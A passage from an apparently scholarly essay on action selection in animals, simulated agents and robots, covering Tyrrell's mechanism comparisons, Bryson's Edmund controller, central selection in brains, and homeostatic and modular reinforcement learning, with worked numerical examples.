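This is a serious difficulty for anyone who extends McFarland's scepticism to people. A scientist who writes a book to persuade readers that intentions do nothing apparently intends to persuade them. But Montefiore's claim is about the concepts people need to explain language, and it does not show that those concepts describe a mechanism in the brain. Kathy Wilkes argued in the same volume that people who attribute an intention to someone are not usually claiming that it corresponds to a particular physical state. Montefiore's argument therefore challenges the conclusion that goals are unnecessary for explaining human behaviour, but it does not address whether a robot with represented goals would be badly designed.

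The argument also doesn't settle whether rats act on represented goals. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have held that only a creature with language can have beliefs. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, recommends treating such claims as starting points for research, and comparing what different species can do before deciding which species the concept applies to. Shea and colleagues give a reason to think that a representation does not need the structure of a sentence. In a restaurant where customers order by number, a cook who receives the order "142" can know to prepare beef with rice, although no part of the number stands for beef or for rice. A rat might represent food in a similarly simple way. People can probably also use representations with separate parts, which they can recombine into new plans.

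Ramnerö and Törneke (2014), in *On Having a Goal*, explain human goals without relying on inner representations. They treat having a goal as a kind of verbal behaviour, in which people follow rules that they or others have put into words. This would explain why people can pursue goals they have never experienced, such as a comfortable retirement. It cannot explain the devaluation experiments, because rats, which have no language, pass the test.

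Noble's denial that intentions cause events in the nervous system goes back to an exchange with Charles Taylor in 1967. Taylor had defended explaining behaviour by its purpose, and Noble objected that this seemed to allow behaviour to differ without any corresponding difference in the nervous system. Taylor replied that even if every piece of behaviour had a matching neural state, the behaviour might form an intelligible pattern while the neural states did not. For example, a man might greet his neighbour with a wave on Monday, a nod on Tuesday and a shout on Wednesday. A list of the nerves and muscles involved would look like three unrelated events, but all three can be explained as greetings.

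Noble concluded that whether explanations by purpose are valid is a conceptual question that measurement could not answer. On this view, the intention to greet someone is not an extra event that sets off the nerve impulses. Noble and Wilkes agreed that if intentions are causes at all, they cannot be causes in the way that a nerve impulse causes a muscle to move.

This argument seems to help McFarland, since it removes intentions from the chain of physical causes. But if an intention is not meant to be a separate event in the nervous system, a physiologist's failure to find one is no evidence that people lack intentions. Like Montefiore's argument, this one has no bearing on whether goals are inefficient.

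Noble has since given purposes a larger causal role. He now argues that processes at the level of the whole organism constrain the random motion of its molecules, and that these constraints are causes, though of a different form from molecular ones. Even if he is right, such a constraint need not represent a goal. The devaluation experiments provide more direct evidence about representation, and they don't depend on whether intentions are causes. A physical state in the rat's brain carries the information that pressing produces a particular food, and that state can affect the rat's muscles in the same way as any other.

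## Which designs did best when simulated animals and robots were tested?

To compare designs, which the devaluation experiments did not do, researchers have to give every design the same job. Simulation makes this practical because a programmer can put different decision-making mechanisms into the same simulated body. Tyrrell (1993) made an influential comparison of this kind in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*. He preferred simulation to robots because the robots of the time could do little except move about, so they had too few competing needs to make choosing an action difficult.

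### An animal with thirteen problems

Tyrrell's animal is a small male that lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. It has to find food and water, keep clean, keep its temperature steady, watch for predators and escape from them. It also has to stay near cover, avoid cliffs and large animals that might trample it, keep away from the edge of the grid, remember where it is, sleep in its den at night and mate. At every step it performs one of 35 actions, such as moving in one of eight directions, freezing, drinking or courting.

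The animal dies when its health falls from 1 to 0. Thirst reduces health by a squared penalty much like Sibly and McFarland's, except that it begins only when the water level drops below 0.25. At a level of 0.15 the animal loses ((0.25 − 0.15)/0.25)², or 0.16, of its health, and at 0.05 it loses 0.64. An animal that fails to escape a predator has a 35 per cent chance of losing between 0.3 and all of its health in one attack.

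The needs interfere with one another. Predators are on average 16 times more likely to notice the animal when it is mating in the open than when it is freezing in cover. The animal can see at most three squares, often makes mistakes, and sometimes sees a predator that isn't there. At night it sees nothing outside its own square.

A mechanism's score is the number of times the animal mates before it dies, in a life of at most ten 500-step days. Survival raises the score only by giving the animal more chances to mate. Tyrrell ran about 1,650 lives for each mechanism in each of four worlds. Three of them changed the standard world's rules for perception, navigation or movement, so that a mechanism could not win just by suiting one set of details.

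### Four mechanisms and their scores

All the mechanisms relied on McFarland and Sibly's assumption that an animal can perform only one action at a time, and none learned from experience. The table gives the scores of four of them after Tyrrell had corrected the faults he could fix without changing their basic designs.

| Mechanism | Average in the standard world | Average over four worlds | Standard deviation between lives |
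|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow (adapted from Rosenblatt and Payton) | 8.09 | 8.31 | 6.63 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 6.23 | 6.26 |
| Lorenz's model | 2.39 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Maes's spreading activation | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The standard deviations are large because luck matters a lot in a single life. An animal with the best mechanism could easily die without mating, while one with a worse mechanism mated ten times. But each average comes from about 6,600 lives, so chance is very unlikely to explain the differences between the averages.

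The *drives* mechanism calculates a strength for each need, picks the strongest need and performs the best action for that need alone. This makes it a *winner-take-all* system, in which the losing needs have no influence on the action. In Tyrrell's first version, the strength of thirst depended only on the water deficit. The animal dithered, and it walked straight over good food whenever some other need was stronger. He then made the strength of thirst equal to

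0.95 × (deficit + deficit × strength of the water cue)

With a deficit of 0.4, thirst has a strength of 0.38 when no water is in sight and 0.76 when the water cue is at its maximum of 1. With no deficit, the strength is zero however near the water is. This change fixed both faults. McFarland had suggested in 1985 that simple competition between drives might fail because a low-priority activity such as grooming would never win. Tyrrell did not have this problem because he could adjust the strengths until each activity won about as often as it should.

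Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, compared motivation to water collecting in a tank. In his model, hunger controls how fast the tank fills, the sight of food helps open the valve, and eating lets the water out. Tyrrell traced the model's low score to the tank, because its level depends on how long the animal has been hungry as well as how hungry it is now. Suppose the inflow at each step equals the food deficit. An animal with a deficit of 0.5 for the last 10 steps has 5 units in its tank, and an animal with the same deficit for 100 steps has 50. The second animal's urge to eat is ten times as strong, even though a meal would benefit both equally.

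Tyrrell noticed that the animal with Lorenz's mechanism seemed more single-minded and purposive than any of the others. Yet it had no representation of a goal, and it scored less than half as much as the animal with drives. McFarland was right to be suspicious of apparent purpose in this case.

### Why Maes's network did worst

Pattie Maes, an artificial intelligence researcher, designed a network in which each node stands for a behaviour, such as "drink" or "approach water". Each node lists the conditions the behaviour requires, those it will probably bring about and those it will probably undo. Input from the senses adds activation to behaviours that suit the present situation, and goals such as "water okay" add activation to behaviours that would achieve them.

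Activation then spreads between nodes. If there is no water within reach, "drink" passes activation back to "approach water", which could bring the animal to water. "Approach water" passes activation forward to "drink", because approaching water would make drinking possible. After each round, the animal performs the most active behaviour whose conditions all hold, if its activation exceeds a threshold. If none qualifies, the threshold drops and activation spreads again.

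Tyrrell found that this arrangement favours approaching things over using them. Suppose the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, with food at its feet and a pool in view. It should eat, because eating helps immediately and walking to the pool doesn't. But "drink" and "approach water" keep strengthening each other, while no other behaviour strengthens "eat" in this way because the animal can already eat. He calculated that, in a simple network with this structure, "approach water" would have more activation than "eat" within five rounds.

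Tyrrell also found no satisfactory way of combining the activation from different nodes. Exploring could lead to food, water or a mate, so "explore" should receive the full activation from all three goals. "Approach food" can also receive activation from three nodes, for eating cereal, eating fruit and catching prey, but all three pass on activation from the same hunger, which should count only once. Adding the inputs exaggerates the value of approaching food, and averaging them undervalues exploring. He settled for a compromise between the two rules, but the animal still rarely ate or drank.

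Of the four mechanisms, Maes's is the closest to being goal-directed in the strict sense, because it contains descriptions of conditions to bring about, and these help to cause the animal's behaviour. Its low score is weak evidence against goals, since its faults come from the way activation spreads, and a different network could have the same goals without the same loops. The goals also didn't shut one another out, because they all fed into the network at once. Tyrrell mentions that Maes had reported good results on problems more like planning, such as those with a definite sequence of steps.

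### Leaving the decision to the last moment

In 1989, the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton proposed the design behind the winning mechanism, which researchers call a *free-flow* hierarchy. General needs are at the top and single actions are at the bottom. "Get food" passes activation to "approach food" and "eat", and "approach food" passes it to movements in particular directions. All the needs pass activation down at the same time, and none is ruled out along the way. The hierarchy makes a choice only at the bottom, where it combines the activation from all the needs and selects the most active action.

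In one of Tyrrell's examples, an animal has rich food to the west, which he values at 0.8, and both food and water to the east, which he values at 0.6 each. Suppose the animal's hunger has a strength of 10 and its thirst a strength of 8, and each need produces a preference for a direction equal to its strength multiplied by the value of the food or water there.

| Direction | Preference from hunger | Preference from thirst | Total |
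|---|---|---|---|
| West (food 0.8) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| East (food 0.6, water 0.6) | 6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |

In a winner-take-all system, the animal acts only on its strongest need, hunger, and goes west to the best food. In a free-flow system, which adds the preferences together, it goes east, where it can both eat and drink. East has the higher total once thirst exceeds about 3.3, even if hunger is still the stronger need.

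Free flow also helps when a need rules out some actions but leaves open which of the others to take. Tyrrell describes an animal with a hazard on one side and food on another. If only avoiding the hazard counts, the animal heads directly away from it. If food counts too, the animal can go towards the food, which is also a safe direction.

Tyrrell's first version, which used free flow alone, failed because movements received preferences from nearly every need, while eating received them only from hunger. The animal kept moving and never ate, drank or mated. He therefore added penalties for actions whose benefit was distant or uncertain, so that approaching remembered water counted for less than drinking. When the penalties were severe, the animal ignored food it could clearly see, even when very hungry. The final version had milder penalties and gave special weight to the strongest preference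 for each action and the strongest against it, instead of simply adding up the preferences.

This mechanism comes closest to holistic control, and it scored a third more than the drives mechanism. Tyrrell attributes the difference to the useful information that a winner-take-all system loses when it discards the losing needs. This supports McFarland's view that good design takes all the relevant factors into account.

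However, this comparison provides little evidence about explicit goals, because both mechanisms combine needs without representing goals. The drives mechanism reconsiders all its needs at every step. Tyrrell did not test a planner, partly because his simulated world has something like 10¹⁰⁰ possible states and rarely behaves as a plan predicts. The comparison therefore did not include an agent that chose a goal by weighing trade-offs and dropped it when conditions changed.

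The animals also used a stored map. When a mechanism chose to approach remembered water, the simulation calculated the direction from the animal's estimate of its own position and its memory of where the water was. A stored position therefore guided the animal's movement, even though the mechanism that chose between needs had no goal.

Tyrrell had hoped to tune every mechanism automatically, but this proved impossible, so he adjusted their settings by hand and spent about the same time on each. He therefore considered the comparison of scores "fairly weak evidence", but he regarded the faults he had traced to their causes as firm findings.

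### A simpler controller in the same world

Seven years later, Joanna Bryson tested a very different controller, Edmund, in Tyrrell's world. Edmund came from work on robots and attends to one thing at a time. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* challenged the assumption that an agent in a dangerous and changing environment must keep all its needs active all the time.

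Edmund ranks activities by priority. At one stage of development, the order for Tyrrell's animal was fleeing, mating, going home, checking for predators, using food and other resources, and sleeping. At every step, the controller goes down the list and selects the first activity whose trigger is present. If the animal senses a predator, it considers only whether to freeze, run or look more closely, however thirsty it is. Some activities consist of short fixed sequences, such as choosing a direction and then moving.

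Going home and checking for predators would have blocked all lower-priority behaviors whenever their triggers were present. Bryson therefore made each of the two unavailable for at least five cycles after it ran. This resembles the time-sharing that McFarland and Lloyd proposed for doves, in which a dominant activity pauses so that a weaker one can occur.

The table shows the average number of matings for Edmund and for Tyrrell's free-flow mechanism, both with food at its original level and with much less food. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which show how much each average would typically vary if Bryson repeated all the runs.

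| World | Edmund | Free flow | Edmund, scarce food | Free flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 (0.19) | 8.09 (0.17) | 8.17 (0.19) | 4.77 (0.12) |
| Changed perception | 4.02 (0.09) | 3.61 (0.09) | 3.56 (0.09) | 2.46 (0.06) |
| Changed navigation | 9.67 (0.20) | 8.16 (0.16) | 10.79 (0.18) | 4.56 (0.12) |
| Changed movement | 11.23 (0.23) | 13.38 (0.23) | 10.74 (0.24) | 12.53 (0.23) |

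With the original food supply, Edmund did better than free flow in three worlds and worse in the fourth, and all four differences were statistically significant. Edmund's average score over the four worlds was 8.51 and free flow's was 8.31, but this difference was not significant. Edmund had a clear overall lead only when food was scarce, averaging 8.3 against 6.1.

Differences in tuning could explain the result with the original food supply. Bryson watched the animal step by step and corrected its mistakes, such as freezing in front of ground predators that then killed it and wandering too far to find its den at nightfall. She then tried random values for six of its thresholds in 4,400 runs, retested the best sets, and raised its average by 25 per cent. That is about twice Edmund's lead in the standard world. Tyrrell's mechanism was not tuned with such a search, which might have helped it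 as much or more, since it had 264 weights to adjust.

Tuning explains less of the difference when food was scarce. In the standard world with little food, Edmund mated 71 per cent more often than the free-flow animal, which is good evidence that it coped better with a change in its surroundings. But Tyrrell had set his weights for a richer world, and new weights might have closed the gap. Edmund's settings were not ideal either, because in the world with changed navigation it did better with less food than with more.

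Bryson's main claim is that the difficulty of tuning is itself a weakness of fully parallel designs. Edmund had 26 thresholds, and all but 6 took one of four standard values. The free-flow mechanism had 339 nodes, and 75 of its weights needed values other than 1 or −1. Bryson wrote Edmund's code for this test in about six days. If evolution or a human designer has to find workable settings by trial and error, a simpler design may end up better than a complex one that would win with perfect settings.

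Bryson's result challenges McFarland's standard of good design more than his view of goals. Edmund's control is not holistic, because an activity at the top of the list makes the rest irrelevant, yet it did about as well as the most holistic mechanism. It did combine several factors in places. For example, when the animal chased a mate, the routine that chose its direction also took account of cliffs and other animals. The result suggests that an agent can do well by making a few important trade-offs and ignoring the rest.

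Edmund also allows a modest kind of goal in the form of a *goal trigger*, which ends an activity when it detects that the task is complete. In Bryson's example, a robot has to pick up a blue block, and the trigger is that the robot is holding one. In McFarland's terms, the activity is goal-achieving, because the robot can recognise the end state without using it to guide its actions. The plan Bryson prints for Tyrrell's animal contains no goal triggers, so Edmund's scores are not evidence for explicit goals.

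### How much does a compromise gain?

Tyrrell attributed free flow's success partly to compromise actions, which are the best for several needs together but not for any one of them. *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) reports that Frederick Crabbe found many researchers who thought compromise useful but few experiments to support them. Crabbe then simulated simple situations in which an agent had to reach something, such as food, or avoid something, such as a dangerous area, and compared its behaviour with the mathematically optimal strategy. Compromise usually helped little.

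A hunting cat shows why this might be so. Suppose two birds are each 10 steps from the cat and 10 steps from each other. The cat can walk straight towards one bird, or walk between them for 4 steps in case one flies away. If both birds are still there after 4 steps, the direct cat has 6 steps left and the compromising cat has about 6.8. If the direct cat's bird has flown, the direct cat is about 8.7 steps from the other bird, while the compromising cat is still about 6.8 steps away. Compromising therefore saves about 1.9 steps if the chosen bird leaves and adds about 0.8 if it stays. It shortens the average walk only if the chance that the chosen bird leaves in the first 4 steps, while the other stays, is more than about 31 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, the average saving is only about half a step.

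In the earlier example, the animal that turns east gains much more because it finds food and water in the same place, whereas the cat finds nothing between the birds. The value of compromise therefore seems to depend on how often one action serves two needs. According to Prescott and colleagues, Crabbe made a related proposal that compromise may be more useful between whole activities, such as finding food and finding shelter, than between individual movements.

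If Crabbe is right, compromise may explain less of free flow's lead over drives than Tyrrell thought. The two mechanisms also differed in other ways, including how they handled delay and uncertainty. Bryson's experience also suggests that compromise was less important. Late in development, she broke up the one activity in which Edmund chose a compromise between resources, because she suspected that the animal was spending too much time feeding.

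None of this affects the rest of McFarland's argument. An agent can weigh all its needs and still choose to serve one at a time, as the rat did when its food and water were far apart. Crabbe's finding is about which action an agent should choose after weighing its needs, not whether it should represent a goal.

In 1997, McFarland and Emmet Spier also compared decision rules for an agent that has to keep itself supplied with two resources. Multiplying each deficit by the strength of its cue can lead such an agent to serve its smaller need first, as it did with the rat that drank although it was hungrier. Suppose a robot has a fuel deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 5, with the pump 12 steps to the right and the tap 2 steps to the left. If the strength of a cue is 1 divided by the distance, fuel scores 0.5 and water scores 2.5, so the robot goes to the tap first. It reaches the tap at step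 2 and the pump at step 16. If it served the larger deficit first, it would reach the pump at step 12 and the tap at step 26.

Neither rule describes a state to reach, so if either did well, that would suggest that represented goals are unnecessary here, but not that they are inefficient.

### Choosing without an arbiter

Tyrrell's mechanisms all have a step that picks one action over the others, and Edmund has a component that selects which activity gets attention. An agent may not need either. Seth (2007), in *The ecology of action selection*, used simulated agents to show that successful choice can come from several loosely connected processes that run in parallel and link sensing to movement. He argues that animals do not really choose between behaviours such as "feeding" and "drinking", which are an observer's names for patterns that arise from interactions between brain, body and surroundings.

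Suppose the farm robot steers by two radio beacons, one at the fuel pump and one at the tap. Each beacon's signal turns the robot's wheels towards that beacon, and has more effect when the beacon is close or the robot is short of what is supplied there. The robot therefore turns towards the place with the better combination of need and distance. As it gets closer, that signal becomes stronger, so the robot tends to stay on course. Once it has refuelled, the pump's signal has less effect, and the robot leaves for the tap. No part of the robot compares fuel with water, although an observer would say that it decided to refuel and then to drink. If the two signals were equally strong, however, the robot might drive between the pump and the tap and reach neither.

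Some real animals have a similar organisation. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, describes the jellyfish *Aurelia aurita*, which has one nerve network for swimming and another for feeding, with few connections between them. Activity in the feeding network can inhibit the swimming rhythm, or sometimes speed it up, but Prescott finds little sign of specialised selection mechanisms in such animals.

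Seth's models are good evidence that an agent can choose sensibly without a central decision-maker. They also support McFarland's claim that an agent can do without represented goals, at least in tasks guided mostly by the senses. They are weaker evidence about problems that require finding a new route or planning several steps ahead, since a beacon's signal doesn't help a robot that has to open a gate first.

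Seth also examined the *matching law*, by which many animals divide their responses between options in proportion to the rewards from each, even when another division would bring them more. According to Prescott and colleagues, Seth found that simple rules that are optimal when many foragers compete also lead each individual to follow this law.

For example, suppose one patch yields 8 items a minute, another yields 2, and ten animals share them. If eight animals feed at the first patch and two at the second, each gets one item a minute and none would gain by moving. If the animals swapped places from time to time but kept these numbers, each would spend about 80 per cent of its time at the first patch and get 80 per cent of its food there. An experimenter who then tested one animal alone might think its rule was poor, although the rule works well among competitors. Similarly, a mechanism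 that scored badly in Tyrrell's simulation of a solitary animal might do better in the surroundings it was designed for.

### The wiring of a central selector

Even if an agent can manage without an arbiter, brains may have one because it can reduce the number of connections they need. Suppose an agent has *n* systems, such as feeding, drinking and escaping, and each must be able to suppress all the others. If each system connects directly to the other *n* − 1, the agent needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If the systems compete through an arbiter instead, each needs only one connection to it and one back, so 2*n* are enough.

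| Number of systems | Direct connections | Connections through a centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 13 | 156 | 26 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 |

A central selector needs fewer connections than the direct design only when there are more than three systems, but the difference then grows quickly. Adding a twenty-first system would take 40 new connections in the direct design and 2 in the central one. The central design is also easier to change, because adding a system does not require adjusting its connection to each existing one. Prescott mentions that engineers could similarly add or remove a robot's abilities with less risk of disrupting the rest of its behaviour.

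Prescott suggests that the need to limit connections may have made central selection a "forced move" in vertebrate evolution, meaning one that the problem more or less imposes on any design. As brains grew, direct connections between all their systems would have taken up more and more tissue. He thinks early animals with a left and a right side may also have been forced to develop a central cluster of nerves, mainly to settle conflicts between systems elsewhere in the body.

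The calculation assumes that every system has to suppress every other one. In the beacon design, the fuel and water systems have no connections with each other because they compete through the robot's wheels. An agent with a fixed order of priority needs only half as many direct connections, since each system has to suppress only those below it. With 20 systems that is 190, still many more than the 40 a central selector needs. However, damage to a central selector could disrupt every activity at once, a disadvantage the count leaves out.

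The best candidate for a central selector in vertebrates is the *basal ganglia*, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. According to Prescott and colleagues, such a selector must receive information about the body and the surroundings, work out how urgent each possible action is, resolve conflicts between actions, and let the winning one proceed while blocking the others. They report a growing consensus that the basal ganglia meet these conditions. Spurrett, however, prefers Paul Cisek's theory of parallel action plans to the idea of a central decider. Cisek thinks that when an animal reaches for something, the competition takes place mainly in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the basal ganglia only bias the result.

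This kind of selector can work with or without explicit goals. It compares the urgency of possible actions. The urgency of going to the pump might come directly from a low tank or from a plan to have a full tank by noon. The wiring argument supports McFarland and Sibly's idea that the influences on behaviour converge somewhere in the brain, but it gives no reason to prefer either source of urgency.

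## Do learning agents need one measure of value or several?

None of the mechanisms in Tyrrell's comparison learned from experience, so he had to set the strength of each need by hand. A learning agent can work out how much each action is worth, but its designer still has to decide what counts as a reward and whether the agent should learn one value for each action or several, one for each need.

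In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number as a reward and enters a new situation. It stores an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, often called the action's *Q-value*. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the value of the best action available next, with that value reduced slightly for the delay. Suppose the farm robot's estimate for driving towards the tap is 5. It drives one step, burns fuel worth 1, and reaches a place where the best action has a value of 8. If each step of delay takes off a tenth, the step was worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the robot might raise its estimate a tenth of the way towards 6.2, from 5 to 5.12. Over many journeys, the estimates for earlier steps along the route come to reflect the value of the water. This is one way the reweigher at the pool could get the figures it needs.

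A *single* learner receives one reward that combines all the agent's needs. A *modular* agent has a separate learner for each need, such as fuel or water, and each learner receives rewards only for its own need. At every step, a rule combines the learners' values to choose the agent's action.

### Reward as relief from a need

A single learner needs a reward that covers fuel, water and all its other needs. Rewarding the agent with a point for each item of food works poorly, because it gives a full agent as much reason to eat as a starving one. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites a finding by Yoshida and colleagues that a simple reward for capturing food did not lead an agent to regulate its internal state.

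Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin solved this problem in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* by calculating the reward from the agent's internal state. The ideal point in McFarland's state space becomes the *set point*, and the agent's *drive* is a measure of its distance from there. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive. In one version of their formula, the drive for food and water is

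drive = √(*d*(food)⁴ + *d*(water)⁴)

where *d* is the size of each deficit. If the agent has only one need, the drive is the square of that deficit. A drink that removes 2 units of thirst is then worth 64 − 36 = 28 to a rat with a water deficit of 8, but only 16 − 4 = 12 to a rat with a deficit of 4.

The formula also makes the agent avoid risk. The rat with a deficit of 4 gets a reward of 12 from a guaranteed drink of 2 units. An even chance of 4 units or nothing gives the same amount of water on average, but an average reward of only 8.

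Unlike Sibly and McFarland's sum of squares, this formula makes the value of a drink depend on hunger as well as thirst. If the rat with a water deficit of 4 also has a food deficit of 8, the same drink lowers its drive only from about 66.0 to 64.1, so the reward falls from 12 to less than 2. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that real needs interfere with one another in this way. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

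They also proved that an agent that maximises its total reward also minimises its total drive over time, provided both totals give less weight to later moments. Without this discounting, the agent would have no reason to hurry. Suppose a rat with a water deficit of 4 waits until the deficit is 6 and then drinks until it has none. It loses 20 in reward and then gains 36, for a total of 16, the same as if it had drunk immediately. If the later reward counts for a tenth less, waiting brings only −20 + 32.4 = 12.4.

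Learning can also supply the forecasts that the moment-by-moment rule lacked, so an agent rewarded for relieving its needs can learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm itself at the signal, because doing so kept its temperature closer to normal after the alcohol.

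The reward has to be based on an estimate, since food and water take time to reach the blood. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this result by assuming that the animal judges from taste how much a drink will help. On this assumption, a sweetener with no calories is rewarding because its taste is misleading. Their simulations show that the model can account for this behaviour, but they don't show that brains calculate a distance from a set point.

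### Competition between learners

A single learner also has a lot to learn, because every additional need multiplies the number of situations it may face. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* calls this the *curse of dimensionality*. A separate learner for water might need to consider only the robot's water level.

With separate learners, the robot needs a rule for combining their values. In this invented example, the barn contains some fuel and some water.

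| Action | Value for fuel | Value for water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the pump | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Drive to the tap | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Drive to the barn | 8 | 6 | 14 |

If the robot adds the values, it goes to the barn. This is much like free-flow selection, except that the values come from learning.

The competing modules that Humphrys designed use a rule called *W-learning*. Each learner proposes only its own best action, and control goes to the learner that would lose the most if another learner's action were taken. This potential loss is its *W-value*. The fuel learner would lose 10 − 4 = 6 if the robot went to the tap, and the water learner would lose 8 − 1 = 7 if it went to the pump, so the robot goes to the tap. It never considers the barn, because going there is not the best action for either need.

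With more than two learners, a learner's loss depends on which of the others is winning, so each has to learn its W-value from experience. When the robot does something other than what a learner proposed, the learner compares the value of its proposal with what followed, and moves its W-value towards the difference. If the winner's action serves the learner's need equally well, the learner loses nothing, and its W-value falls until it no longer competes.

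W-learning prevents several small gains from outweighing one large loss. Suppose crossing a field would be worth 2 to each of three learners but −5 to the safety learner, because of a tractor. A robot that added the values would cross, for a net gain of 1. Under W-learning it would stay where it was, because the safety learner would lose more by crossing than any other learner would lose by staying. The robot gives up a small gain if all the values are correct, but W-learning may save it if the danger is greater than the safety learner has estimated.

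Both rules still need a common scale. If the engineer tripled all the water learner's rewards, the sum for the tap would rise to 28 and the sum for the barn to 26, so the adding robot would go to the tap instead. The learners' W-values would change in the same way. Using separate learners therefore only postpones the comparison between fuel and water until the robot chooses an action.

### When each learner expects to be in control

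Adding separately learned values can lead to bad choices even if the scale is right. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars analysed this problem in a 2003 paper on *Q-decomposition*, a method that divides the total reward among several learners and adds up their values to choose each action. The problem arises because each learner in ordinary Q-learning estimates the future by assuming that the best action for its own need will come next, although the robot may do what is best for another need.

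For example, suppose the robot can go to the barn, which is now worth 6 for fuel and 6 for water, or drive to a junction. From the junction it can reach either the pump, worth 10 for fuel, or the tap, worth 10 for water, but not both. Ignoring delay, the barn is worth 12 and the junction 10. But the fuel learner values the junction at 10, as if the robot will go on to the pump, and the water learner also values it at 10, as if the robot will go on to the tap. These values add up to 20, which is more than the barn's 12, so the robot goes to the junction.

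The same error can stop a robot from moving at all. A robot might have three needs and stand one step from each of three places that supply them. Each supply is worth 10, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth. If the robot moves to one place, it gets 10 now, and each of the other two learners expects 8.1, because the robot must return to the middle and go out again. The total is 26.2. If the robot stands still, each learner expects its own supply at the next step, which is worth 9, for a total of 27. The robot therefore stands still, and it faces the same choice at the next step. W-learning would avoid this, because no learner would propose standing still, but it would still send the robot to the junction in the previous example.

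Russell and Zimdars solved this by having each learner base its estimates on the actions the robot actually takes. If the robot always goes from the junction to the pump, the water learner finds that the junction brings no water and lowers its estimate to 0. The sum falls to 10, and the robot chooses the barn. Under standard conditions for this kind of learning, the sum ends up equal to the value a single learner would find from the combined reward.

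This makes the learners less independent, because each one's values now depend on what the others make the robot do. It also means that, once learning is complete, a modular agent makes the same choices as a single learner with the same total reward. Any advantage of separate learners must come from learning faster or coping better with change.

### One network against four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate learners have such an advantage. Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had four internal levels, one for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each level dropped by 0.004 at every step and rose when the agent moved to a square containing the matching resource. The resources never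 ran out, but an agent that stayed with one would run short of the other three.

The single agent used one neural network, and the modular agent used four smaller ones whose values it added at every step. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable connections in total, saw the nine squares around it and all four internal levels, and learned during a single run of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues scored each agent by adding up how far its four levels were from their set points and averaging that sum over the second half of the run.

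Learning agents usually have to try some actions at random, or they may settle for the first adequate solution. Dulberg and colleagues started their agents with entirely random actions and varied the number of steps over which the share of random actions fell to 1 per cent. The single agent improved as this period increased towards 10,000 steps, but the modular agent did as well as the best single agents, or better, with a period of only one step. They suggest that the modular agent's learners explore for one another. When the agent goes to the food, for example, the water learner finds out about places that it would not have chosen.

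In another test, they fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, a value neither agent had encountered. The single agent then controlled the other three levels much less well and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without needing random actions and coped well with changes in their surroundings. They also still regulated their internal levels well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to exploration and more efficient representation.

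The 2022 experiment is good evidence that separate learners can help, but the two agents differed in more than their number of networks. The single agent's reward came from Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which one large deviation makes the other needs count for less. If one level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its set point, and the agent reduces another level's shortfall from 4 to 3, the combined drive falls by only about 0.4. The matching learner in the modular agent would receive a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 for the same improvement. The single agent may therefore have had trouble partly because its reward for meeting the other needs was so small. A single learner rewarded for reducing the sum of squared deviations would not have this problem, but the 2022 comparison did not include one.

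The task also made it easy to combine the learners. All four needs had the same set point and fell at the same rate, so it was reasonable to add the learners' values without weights. The agents halved a reward's value with each step of delay, so a learner's mistaken assumption about who would control later actions had little effect. Dulberg and colleagues chose this setting because it suited the single agent best, but it may have helped the modular agent too. They suggest that a more complex way of combining the values, such as another learner that adjusts each need's weight, might work better than addition.

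*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the parts of the modular agent as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. They compete at every step, so a fall in any internal level can change one sub-agent's values and with them the agent's choice. A modular agent can therefore be under holistic control, as a single learner can, and McFarland's argument for weighing all the needs does not favour either design.

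### The dispute over a single reward

The choice between one measure of value and several is also part of a wider dispute about intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver joined Singh, Precup and Sutton in proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises a reward for food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. On this view, an agent can learn all these abilities by maximising a single number.

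Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that an agent with several objectives should receive a separate reward for each one, rather than a single number (a *scalar*). One reason is that a weighted sum, the simplest way to combine rewards, can never select some sensible compromises. Suppose a robot that is 10 units short of both fuel and water can get 10 units of fuel at the pump, 10 units of water at the tap, or 4 units of each in the barn. If the weights for fuel and water add up to 1, the barn always scores 4 and either the pump or the tap scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot go to the barn.

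This objection applies to weighted sums, not to single-number measures in general. Under the squared-deficit measure, the robot's penalty would be 100 after going to the pump or the tap, but only 36 + 36 = 72 after going to the barn. A learner can use such a measure, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, if its internal levels are part of the situation it learns about. The same litre of water can then bring a different reward each time.

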